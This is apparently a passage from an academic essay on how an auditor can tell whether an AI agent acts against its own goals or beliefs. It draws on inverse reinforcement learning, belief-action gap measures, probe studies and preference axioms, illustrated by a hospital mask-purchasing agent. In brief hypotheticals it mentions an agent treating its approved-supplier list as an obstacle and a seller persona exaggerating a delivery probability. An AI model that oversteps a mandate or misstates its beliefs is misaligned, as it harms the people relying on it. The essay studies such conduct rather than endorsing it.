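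A commenter there took almost the opposite view and said a being that cares about both hunger and thirst is more advanced than one that cares only about hunger. The hospital has a similar reason to object, since each rule it adds to the mandate makes the goal longer, but following more rules doesn't make an agent less rational.

A more serious difficulty arises even if simplicity is only a guide to what the agent wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The paper splits the agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ fits the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the agent's observed policy.

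Now suppose that the purchasing agent always buys the dearer of two otherwise identical offers. At least four pairs fit this behaviour:

| How the agent plans | What it wants | What it loses by its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | To spend as much as possible | Nothing |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | To spend as little as possible | The price difference, every time |
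| Follows a fixed rule, whatever the reward | Nothing | Nothing |
| Picks the option with the highest reward | To follow that same rule | Nothing |

The agent makes a mistake with every purchase on one reading and never makes one on the other three. More observation won't show which reading is correct, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy.

Nor will simplicity help much. For any planner $p$, define its negative by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. If $p$ maximises reward, then $-p$ minimises it. It follows that

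$$(-p)(-R) = p\big(-(-R)\big) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so a rational planner with reward $R$ and an anti-rational planner with reward $-R$ produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by $K$, the length of the shortest program that outputs the object in question. Getting from one pair to the other takes only two minus signs, so for some small constant $c$,

$$\big|K(p,R) - K(-p,-R)\big| \le c.$$

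One pair may still be a few bits shorter, but the choice of programming language also changes the lengths, possibly by more than that. Such a small difference is a poor reason to conclude that an agent loves spending rather than hates it.

They also make a stronger claim, that the pairs people would find reasonable are more complex than degenerate ones such as the last two rows of the table. Any program for a pair that fits the policy also yields the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair, so the degenerate pairs are always close to the minimum complexity. The claim that reasonable pairs are more complex than this is a conjecture about humans. One of their reasons is that a reasonable account has to quantify each bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have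 to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This is less convincing, because an account can be complicated and still be the shortest one that generates the behaviour. Physicists could similarly posit an empty initial state and a "law" that lists every later event, but that hardly seems a reason for them to give up on simplicity. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, though, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its biases.

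Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Someone who chooses the goal after seeing the behaviour can therefore call it irrational as easily as rational. For example, the purchasing agent's order counts as a mistake under any goal that a different order would have served better.

They propose adding "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody can deduce from observation. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Where an artificial agent's assumptions should come from is still an open question.

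### Goals fixed in advance

In the hospital case, the obvious source for the goal is the manager's message, which she sent on Tuesday before the agent had ordered anything. A judge who holds to that message can't excuse the extra 60 dollars by later deciding that the agent liked cancelled orders, so the money counts as waste. The problem with minus signs also disappears, because the judge no longer infers the reward from the agent's conduct. This approach works especially well for a mandate, since the hospital can hold the agent to its task without claiming that the agent wants to do it.

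A stated goal may be too vague to give a verdict, however. Return to the original choice between Alder and Birch. Keep the same prices and delivery chances, but let masks by Friday be worth $V$ instead of 1,000 dollars. If the agent has to order from one of the two, Birch is better when

$$0.95V - 520 > 0.6V - 400, \qquad \text{that is, when } V > 343 \text{ (roughly)}.$$

The manager asked for the lowest cost by Friday. Her words could mean that Friday was essential, which favours Birch, or that price came first, which favours Alder. If the auditor chooses $V$ after seeing the order, the auditor can again reach whichever verdict they like.

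A statement can also be insincere. The manager might write "lowest cost" because the procurement rules demand it, while expecting the agent to choose her usual supplier. An agent's own statements may be insincere too. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) considers the theory that an agent believes exactly what it would affirm. He objects that this theory constrains only the agent's assent and dissent, so it predicts almost none of the agent's conduct. If a purchasing agent says it wants to save money but never acts accordingly, its statement is little evidence that it wants to.

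Even sincere people are unreliable judges of what is rational and of what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a decision problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. They also cite evidence that question order affects how people assess their own values.

Finally, the agent may not be pursuing its stated goal, as with the disobedient agent that treated the list of approved suppliers as an obstacle. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent fails by its own standards then has to infer its goal from its conduct, but can avoid circularity by testing that goal on separate data. For example, the auditor could infer a goal from the orders up to June, write it down, and test it on the orders from July. $U_\pi$ would be no use here, because a function built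 from the June record gives no July order a higher value than any other.

### How irrational an agent can be

Interpretationism, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, holds that to have beliefs and desires is to behave, in speech as well as action, in ways that can be suitably interpreted as rational given those beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* describes the behaviour of language agents, such as one that plans a Valentine's Day party, as well suited to this kind of interpretation.

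Jago describes Dennett's method in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*. The interpreter assumes that the system is rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. For the purchasing agent, the interpreter would assume that it has read the prices and wants cheap masks, and predict that it will order from the cheapest supplier it expects to deliver on time.

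Interpretationism implies that an agent that always buys the more expensive offer wants to spend. The alternative reading, that it wants to save but always does the opposite, is not a serious candidate. Both readings predict the same purchases, so prediction alone doesn't favour the first. The presumption of rationality does, and it is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related point, that Dennett already brings a view about preferences to the object he interprets. It adds that his purpose is to predict behaviour, not to find out what people prefer in order to satisfy those preferences.

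If attributing beliefs requires rational behaviour, there is a limit to how irrational an agent can be, because a sufficiently irrational one has no beliefs for its actions to conflict with. Cherniak quotes Dennett as holding that the more irrational an agent appears, the weaker the grounds for ascribing any beliefs to it. Davidson went further about preferences, doubting that anything could clearly convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* at the same time. On that view, the agent's apparently circular preferences among Birch, Cedar and Dogwood would suggest that the auditor had misread it.

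Not every theory of belief has this consequence. *AI Wellbeing* also considers the idea that a language agent believes something if its memory contains a sentence that says so. An agent could then store "Birch is better" but order from somebody else every time, and each order would conflict with its belief.

Cherniak's position is more moderate. He begins with a story in which Sherlock Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", then watches his opponent run to the photograph she has hidden. Holmes could predict this because he knew what she wanted and believed. If having beliefs required perfect rationality, a forgetful or careless opponent would have none, and Holmes could not use them to predict what she would do. If it required no rationality, any action would be as likely as any other. Cherniak concludes that an agent must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions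 that seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires.

He also requires "negative rationality", meaning that the agent must not attempt too many inappropriate actions. Without this requirement, something that behaved at random would eventually do enough appropriate things to qualify as having any given belief.

Cherniak leaves room for real irrationality by distinguishing what an agent must infer to have beliefs at all from what it ought to infer, which is everything that is sound, feasible for it, and apparently useful. The first requirement is weaker, so an agent can meet it and have beliefs, yet sometimes fail to act on them as it should. Cherniak thinks Davidson is wrong about circular preferences, because inconsistency is often the best explanation of what people say and do. For example, people tend to recall different beliefs in different situations, so they never notice the conflict.

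Suppose the purchasing agent names the better of two suppliers in its log before each of 200 orders. If it then orders from that supplier 188 times, the log predicts its behaviour well, and the other 12 orders look like lapses from beliefs it holds. If the log and the orders match only about 100 times, the log predicts no better than a coin flip and is weak evidence of any belief. If the agent orders from the other supplier 188 times, the log again predicts its behaviour well, but in reverse. The most likely explanation is that the auditor has misunderstood the entries, perhaps because they record which supplier to avoid. Testing for beliefs in a language model's internals could help to check this.

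Past a certain point, more apparent violations are evidence against the interpretation. Cherniak admits that this point is vague. Dennett had asked what could justify any standard short of perfection, and Cherniak answers that the standard depends on the particular agent's psychology, including which inferences it finds easy and what it has in mind at the time. Someone who is thinking both that playing the trumpet will anger the landlord and that she is playing the trumpet should conclude that the landlord will be angry. Failing to conclude this is less serious if she has never put the two thoughts together. For a language model, the equivalent might be whether both facts were in its context window or one was in a file it hadn't opened.

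Dennett suggested starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards as needed. Jago objects that this isn't a method without an account of how far to revise. He rejects setting a single level of logical competence for each agent, because competence varies by subject. A mathematician who has spent months on one theorem can follow far harder reasoning about it than in other fields. Similarly, a purchasing agent might handle long contracts but make mistakes when one supplier prices masks by the box and another prices them individually. An auditor would therefore have to set the level separately for each kind of decision.

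### What to fix before looking at the data

Before opening the order log, an auditor should write down whose goal is the standard and what its vague terms mean. For the hospital, this includes how many dollars it is worth to have masks by Friday, or at least a range. If the verdict changes within that range, as it does for Alder and Birch when the range includes 343 dollars, the auditor should record no verdict for that order.

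The auditor should also list the features of an outcome that count. The list can reasonably include price, cancellation fees, delivery date and the supplier's approval, but not which other supplier was on offer. Because goals can change legitimately, the auditor should specify in the list who may change the agent's goal and how. In the same document, the auditor should state where the agent's beliefs will come from and what the agent could feasibly have worked out with the information it had.

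A claim about the agent's operative goal takes more preparation, because the auditor must choose which orders to use for inferring the goal and which to keep for the test. Writing down one or two rival goals, such as preferring suppliers that reply quickly, also helps. If the agent often violates the first goal in the test but almost never violates a rival, the auditor probably inferred the wrong goal. If no goal on the list predicts the orders better than chance, the auditor has no basis for saying that the agent acted against its own goal, although its orders may still have breached the mandate.

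## Acting against one's own beliefs

The purchasing agent wrote in its log that Birch was the better choice and then ordered from Cedar, so the auditor had a record of both the belief and the action that conflicted with it. Most agents leave no such log entry, so the auditor has to find out what they believed in some other way. Every method of doing this can make a sensible agent look irrational or hide a real conflict.

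### Asking, probing and watching choices

The simplest way to find out what a language model believes is to ask it. An auditor can prompt the model to state a probability, or ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability the model assigns to each answer. These probabilities may be very inaccurate. In the experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, every model was overconfident about its chance of succeeding at a task, and several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

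An overconfident report can still be useful here, because the model may be accurately reporting an overconfident belief. A report that has no connection with the decision is a bigger problem. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, warn that later training could teach a model to state distorted probabilities while something else determines its actions. Stating a belief sometimes changes what people choose next, so Yamin and colleagues ask for the belief and the decision in separate conversations. But a model that answers in a separate conversation works the question out again, and may use information that played no part in the decision.

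Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for its beliefs without asking it. As a neural network processes text, its intermediate layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small statistical model, to predict some fact from those numbers, such as whether Alder's van has left. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the information is present in the activations, but the agent may not have used it. The probe may also have computed the answer itself from other information in the activations, or it may be too weak to detect a belief that the agent holds firmly.

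Reports and probes can disagree, and neither is always more accurate. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five tests on strategic games. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found the reverse on 15 positions in a maze. Their model correctly answered every question about which neighbouring squares were blocked, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. If the agent acted on a false belief, accuracy is the wrong way to choose between a report and a probe, because the more accurate one doesn't explain the action.

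An auditor can also infer beliefs from choices. Suppose supplier A charges 20 and supplier B charges 10, and on-time delivery is worth $V$. An agent that picks A reveals only that

$$V(p_A - p_B) > 10,$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are its probabilities of on-time delivery. That is true if $V$ is 100 and the probabilities differ by 0.2, and also if $V$ is 20 and they differ by 0.6. To get at the probabilities, the auditor has to fix the values, for instance by stating payoffs in the instructions and assuming that the agent adopts them. A series of bets can then narrow the range. A bet that wins $r$ points if the delivery is on time and loses one point otherwise is worth taking if the agent's probability is above $1/(r+1)$. An agent that accepts the bet at 4 to 1 but refuses it at 2 to 1 therefore puts the chance somewhere between 20% and 33%.

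As with goals, the auditor has to infer the belief from decisions other than the one under judgement.

### The belief-action gap

With a belief and a set of values in hand, an auditor can measure how large a conflict is. Let $b(s)$ be the probability the agent assigns to state $s$, and $u(s,a)$ the value to the agent of taking action $a$ in that state. The belief-action gap is the expected value the agent gave up, by its own lights, through not choosing the best action:

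$$R(a) = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[u(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[u(s,a)].$$

Even an agent with no gap at all may do worse than it would if it knew the true state. The value of perfect information is the amount it could expect to gain by learning the state before choosing:

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,\big[\max_{a'} u(s,a')\big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[u(s,a')].$$

When one adds the two, the value of the best single action cancels. What remains is the expected local regret, which is the average amount by which the chosen action falls short of the best action in each state:

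$$\Delta(a) = R(a) + I = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,\big[\max_{a'} u(s,a') - u(s,a)\big].$$

Suppose now that on-time delivery is worth 100. The agent gives A a 0.9 chance of being on time and B a 0.4 chance, and treats the two as independent. It has to order from one of them, and it orders from B.

| Which supplier would be on time | Probability | Value of A | Value of B | Loss from choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
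| Both | 0.36 | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.54 | 80 | −10 | 90 |
| Only B | 0.04 | −20 | 90 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.06 | −20 | −10 | 0 |

The expected value of A is $0.9 \times 100 - 20 = 70$, and that of B is $0.4 \times 100 - 10 = 30$, so $R = 40$. An agent that knew in advance who would deliver could expect

$$0.36 \times 90 + 0.54 \times 80 + 0.04 \times 90 + 0.06 \times (-10) = 78.6,$$

so $I = 78.6 - 70 = 8.6$. The total is 48.6. The table gives the same figure more directly, since choosing B costs anything only if A alone would have been on time, and $0.54 \times 90 = 48.6$.

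Only the 40 counts against the agent. If it had ordered from A, $R$ would have been zero, but $I$ would still have been 8.6 because that part of the loss comes from not knowing the future. By the agent's own probabilities, B has a 46% chance of turning out to be the better order, and in those cases an auditor who looked only at results would miss the conflict.

The figures depend on which actions the auditor counts as available. Suppose the agent could pay a fee of 1 to find out for certain who will deliver on time. Checking before ordering would be worth 77.6, so an agent that ordered from A without checking would have a gap of 7.6. Failing to check can therefore conflict with the agent's own beliefs if checking was an option.

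### Values inferred from an agent's own moves

Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities for gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small language model with public weights. The model received a maze drawn in text characters on a 9-by-9 grid and had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, moving one square at a time. At every step it received the whole maze but not its earlier moves. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. For each decision, they recorded the move the model made when forced to answer immediately and the move it made after writing out its reasoning.

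They took the model's beliefs from probes for its position, whether it held the key, and whether the door was open. For its values they used inverse reinforcement learning, the method whose limits Armstrong and Mindermann studied. They gave each state a value $g(s)$ and assumed that the model favours moves that lead to more valuable states:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\,g(T(s,a))}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\,g(T(s,a'))}},$$

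where $T(s,a)$ is the state that move $a$ leads to. They then adjusted $g$ to fit the moves the model had made.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected local regret $\Delta$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |

At face value, reasoning made the model's moves much more consistent with its beliefs and goals, but made its belief about the maze vaguer. Most of this is not visible in the total, which fell by only 15% while $R$ fell by 43%.

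The main weakness is that Okcu and colleagues inferred the agent's values from the same kind of conduct that they then used the values to judge. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves from unfamiliar states before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among the four possible moves would be right 25% of the time. When a set of values fails to predict about seven moves in ten, a move that conflicts with those values is weak evidence that the agent did something it thought was worse. The circularity can also hide cases where an agent does act against its beliefs, since values fitted to an agent's moves tend to make those moves look good. The researchers also fitted one set of values before reasoning and another after it, so the figures 0.467 and 0.268 are not directly comparable.

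A control experiment in another maze suggests that the method can work. There the fitted values predicted 45.4% of the model's moves, but when Okcu and colleagues trained them on the shortest routes instead, their accuracy was 96.0%. The activations evidently contained enough information to rank the moves well, although the model's own moves didn't follow any ranking of this simple form very closely.

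The beliefs are also hard to measure. On unfamiliar states, the probe identified the model's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The model had the whole maze in view, so much of this uncertainty may come from the probe. An imprecise reading can lower $R$ even if the agent has not changed. Suppose that the purchasing agent assigns 0.9 to A and 0.4 to B, but a poor probe reads 0.6 and 0.5. Both suppliers then appear to be worth 40. The order from B gets $R = 0$ and $I = 27$, so a conflict of 40 between the agent's beliefs and its action is mistaken for ignorance.

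Okcu and colleagues partly address this worry by looking at the 2,465 decisions where every probe gave the right answer both times. $R$ still fell from 0.514 to 0.288 on these decisions. But a probe can favour the right square and still spread its remaining probability more widely, and the decoded beliefs did become more spread out here too. $R$ also fell when they changed how strongly the formula ties moves to values. The fall seems to be tentative evidence that reasoning helps, but its size may not be reliable.

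Three of the model's mistakes can be judged irrational without inferring its values. Each time, the model moved into a wall even though its answer to a separate question correctly stated that the way was blocked. Moving into a wall gets it no closer to the goal on any sensible reading of the task. However, Okcu and colleagues picked these cases from a set of failures, so the cases show that such conflicts happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

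They also repeatedly interrupted the model as it reasoned and forced it to answer, to track which move it favoured. In the median case, the favoured move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning text. Before that it changed often, but rarely because the model had corrected a mistake about the maze. When the favoured move changed, the accuracy of the model's answers to six questions about its current position changed in only 14 of 682 cases.

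The written reasoning strongly affected the model's move. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model gave 60% to 67% probability to the move that matched the inserted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to its original move. By contrast, adjusting the activations to favour a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random adjustment of the same size. Other adjustments might have worked better, but these results give auditors a reason to read an agent's written reasoning as well as probe its internals.

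### Games and bets with stated payoffs

Researchers can avoid guessing at an agent's values by putting it in a game and telling it to score as many points as possible. Sobotka and colleagues had three open-weight models play many rounds of a game against an opponent. Each player chose A or B, and the prompt listed the points for every combination. The opponent picked A with a fixed probability that the model had to work out from past rounds. The researchers used a probe to read the model's estimate of the opponent's strategy, then calculated which move would have been best if that estimate were right.

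Acting on the model's decoded belief would have earned more than its own play in about 95% of games, though this figure includes games where the gain was tiny. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 34.4% of the way from random play to perfect play, and acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. Sobotka and colleagues also call this a belief-action gap, but they measure it by the points the better move would earn against the real opponent, whereas $R$ uses the agent's own probabilities.

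Part of the explanation is that the models favoured the label "A". They often gave the best move a probability above 0.9 when it was called "A", but much less when it was called "B". When the researchers swapped the labels, the preference followed the letter. A purchasing agent with the same habit would favour whichever supplier its order form labelled "A".

The probe's results are open to doubt here too. Sobotka and colleagues trained a similar predictor on only the information in the prompt, and it predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did. The 95% figure depends on the model's belief about that strategy, but the probe may have been tallying the opponent's past moves rather than detecting the model's belief. Their better evidence doesn't rely on a probe: the models also made poor use of the estimates they stated in words.

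When the researchers pushed the models' activations towards a different belief about the opponent, play moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed play more but didn't reliably earn more points. The models had to answer with a single letter, so it's unclear how much better they would do with room to reason. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model from OpenAI, the gap largely closed in games with two moves but came back in games with three.

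Conflicts also appear when a model can decline to answer. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models often give useful estimates of how likely their answers are to be right, but still answer when the penalty for a mistake is high. They score much worse than they would if they abstained whenever their stated confidence was too low. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining scores 0. Answering has a positive expected score only above 90% confidence. A model that answers at 60% confidence has an expected score of −3, so $R = 3$.

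Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch in betting. They asked seven models how likely various future events were, then gave them prediction-market odds and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event a higher probability than the market odds imply should bet on it, whatever the size of the stake. No model bet on the right side more than 79% of the time under any of the methods used, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so inability probably doesn't explain the mismatch.

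Seeing the market's odds might have changed the models' minds. But an agent that moves part of the way from its own estimate towards the market's should bet less, not switch sides. A better reason for caution is that a count of wrong sides treats every mistake alike. Consider a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens and costs $q$. For an agent with probability $p$, betting on the wrong side gives

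$$R = 2\,|p - q|.$$

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and is priced at 50 cents. An agent that sells the contract when its own beliefs favor buying loses 2 cents in expected value, relative to buying, if its probability for the event is 0.51, and 80 cents if it is 0.90. A small random variation in the reported probability could produce the first mistake but is unlikely to produce the second.

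Pal and colleagues also measured how far each bet was from the best one, not just its direction. When they told the models to value money logarithmically, which rewards caution, most did worse on this measure than a rule of never betting.

In another experiment, the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it backed down. An agent guided by its beliefs should back down more readily on answers it is less sure of. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that confidence and firmness always rise together, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, which means it tended to back down more readily on answers it was more sure of. When the researchers told Llama to stick to its confident beliefs and be flexible about the rest, its overall score rose from 0.59 to 0.75, using a different measure of confidence.

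### When a reported belief explains the decision

When an agent's action doesn't match its reported belief, the agent may have acted against its belief, or the report may not reflect the belief the agent acted on. Yamin and colleagues devised ways to test for the second possibility without knowing what the agent values.

Suppose the purchasing agent says 0.6 every time somebody asks about Alder, but mostly orders from Alder on the days when Alder turns out to be punctual. It evidently has information that the 0.6 leaves out. An auditor who calculated $R$ from the 0.6 would find conflicts that don't exist. If the report $p$ contains everything the agent knows about the outcome $\theta$, then the action $a$ should say nothing more about the outcome once one knows the report:

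$$a \perp \theta \mid p.$$

An agent that reports and acts at random would also pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues add another. As the agent's reported probability of an outcome rises, its choices should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if that outcome occurs.

Both tests allow any values that depend only on the action and the outcome. If values could also depend on other details of the case, a function like Shah's would fit any behavior.

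Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four medical tasks: diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, using 200 cases per task and five repetitions. The model gave the probability that the patient had the condition in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or declined to decide.

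In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information about the patient that the reported probability did not, though often only a little. Knowing the decision as well as the report reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The models did better on the test of direction. Their choices clearly moved the right way in nine combinations and clearly failed the test in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever.

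Passing both tests wouldn't prove that an agent believes what it reports, since a clever enough liar could pass too. Yamin and colleagues show that passing only makes the agent indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from some nearly rational agent that does hold the belief. They also found that models that did well on these tests did not necessarily report probabilities consistent with the axioms of probability, which is a separate requirement.

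In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) begin with many answers from each model instead of one report. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three domains: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, identifying the secret werewolf in a party game, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. They used 16 prompts for each case. In three, they asked how likely something was, using different formats. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, mostly stating a probability threshold, betting odds or how bad an error would be.

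They then assumed that a single hidden number $z$, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the probability of a yes is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ is the natural logarithm of the odds. The model should therefore say yes more often as its belief rises, and it is evenly split when $\operatorname{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$. If the answers had little to do with one another, no single number could predict them.

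Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's belief, as a single number, from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the predictions rank every pair of cases correctly, predictions for the strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. For the best of these models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower, and those models' stated probabilities predicted their other answers less well.

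Smolin and Wilder measure whether an agent is predictable, but a predictable agent can still have a nonzero gap. Suppose the hospital says that a late delivery is four times as costly as an unnecessary express fee. The agent should then pay the fee whenever it thinks the chance of lateness is above 20%. If it pays only above 40%, one belief still predicts its choices perfectly. But at 30%, paying has an expected cost of 0.7 fees and not paying costs 1.2, so it loses an expected half a fee each time. Smolin and Wilder checked for this and found that the strongest of three models they compared in detail came closest to the thresholds in its instructions, while weaker ones often required more certainty for a bet than for an equivalent decision worded differently.

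Differences in models and methods could help explain why these results appear to conflict with those of Pal and colleagues. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and compared each bet with a belief measured by one method at a time. Smolin and Wilder included much newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, and pooled many answers, which reduced the effect of any unusual one. Their weaker models also treated bets differently. Greater ability may not fully explain the difference in results, though, because Pal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy poorly predicted its consistency.

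For a one-off yes-or-no decision by a very capable model, an auditor can reasonably start from the model's stated probability. If the model is weaker, there are more than two options, or the task is long, the auditor should first check that the stated probability predicts what the model does.

### Who holds the belief

All this assumes that the report and the action come from the same believer. With a language model, the believer could be at least three things: the model itself (the trained weights that every user shares), a running instance (those weights together with the text of one conversation), or a persona (the character that the model plays). Smolin and Wilder discuss the distinction, citing David Chalmers and others. On the interpretationist view, the believer is whichever of these one has to credit with beliefs to predict the behaviour best.

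Smolin and Wilder tested the difference between a model and its instances, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 with 30 cases in each domain. They had each model start reasoning about a case several times, without asking for a number, and then asked for a probability several times from each start. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the initial reasoning. Evidence from one line of reasoning helped to predict decisions made after another, so the instances had a good deal in common, but evidence from the same line usually predicted better.

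If one instance of the purchasing agent says on Tuesday that Birch is better, and another orders from Alder on Wednesday, the auditor may have found a disagreement between two instances, which is not much like a person acting against her better judgement. The same doubt applies to every experiment that asks for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations, including the medical tests.

Their experiment doesn't compare personas. Suppose the hospital uses a model to buy masks and Birch uses the same model to sell them. The seller says Birch is 99% likely to deliver on time, and the buyer says 95%. If personas hold beliefs, this is an ordinary difference of opinion. If the model holds them, at least one of the numbers isn't what it believes. One could test this by offering both personas bets on the delivery. If the seller accepts only odds that make sense at 95%, it was probably exaggerating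 when it said 99%.

Even a single instance of a model may not keep the same belief throughout a conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten items and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each question, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which item it had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns when the items were numbers and 23% when they were things such as animals. Most of the models changed their answer at least once in every game.

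Luo and colleagues call this a drift in the model's goal. But the model may never have made a choice, and each copy may have named whatever item fitted the answers so far. The models could keep to a choice that was written in the conversation. A belief about Alder's reliability should be steadier than a secret choice, because the evidence for it stays in the text. Still, an auditor should be wary of assuming that an agent has made a judgement it never wrote down.

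An auditor can also copy the purchasing agent's conversation, including its reasoning, just before it places the order, and ask several copies the question about Alder while the original continues. This measures the belief of the instance placing the order, at the time it orders, without letting the question influence the order. If the copies all answer about 0.6 and the original orders from Alder at the old prices of 400 and 520 dollars, the agent has probably acted against its belief. If the answers range from 0.5 to 0.95, they fall on both sides of 0.83, the point at which Alder becomes the better order, and the auditor has no settled belief to compare with the order.

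## Breaking the axioms of consistent choice

An auditor can check whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another without knowing what the agent believes, because the check requires only the choices.

### Four axioms of preference

$A \succeq B$ means that an agent finds $A$ at least as good as $B$, and $A \succ B$ means that it finds $A$ strictly better. Completeness requires that $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$ for any two options. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. The purchasing agent would violate completeness if, comparing a mask that fits better with one that arrives a day sooner, it neither preferred one nor found them equally good. A small discount can distinguish this from indifference. An indifferent agent should prefer whichever mask becomes a dollar cheaper, while an agent with no ranking may still have none after the discount.

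Transitivity requires that if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$. The agent that picked Birch over Cedar, Cedar over Dogwood, and Dogwood over Birch broke this axiom.

Independence concerns options with uncertain results. If $A \succ B$, then for any third option $C$ and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$pA + (1-p)C \;\succ\; pB + (1-p)C.$$

Suppose the agent prefers Birch to Cedar, then learns of a 30% chance that the hospital will cancel whatever the agent orders. It should still prefer Birch, because the cancellation would be the same either way.

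People often break this axiom. The textbook chapter *Preferences and Utility*, from Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, gives the best-known case, the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a lottery with a 10% chance of 2.5 million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10% chance of 2.5 million to an 11% chance of one million. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies

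$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(2.5) + 0.89\,u(1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(2.5),$$

and the second implies the reverse. No utility function fits both.

The fourth axiom, continuity, requires that if $A \succ B \succ C$, the agent prefers a gamble between $A$ and $C$ to $B$ when the chance of $A$ is high enough, and prefers $B$ when that chance is low enough. An agent that refuses any risk of contaminated masks, however tiny, violates this axiom. An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

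### A test with prices and budgets

Economists can rarely ask a shopper to rank every pair of options, so they infer preferences from purchases. If an agent buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, it has revealed a preference for the first. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, if a chain of such preferences leads from bundle $x$ to bundle $y$, the agent must never buy $y$ at prices where $x$ is strictly cheaper.

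Suppose the hospital gives its agent 10 dollars a week for small boxes of masks and gloves, and the prices swap between weeks.

| | Price of masks | Price of gloves | Bought (masks, gloves) | Cost | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| Week 2 | 2 | 1 | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

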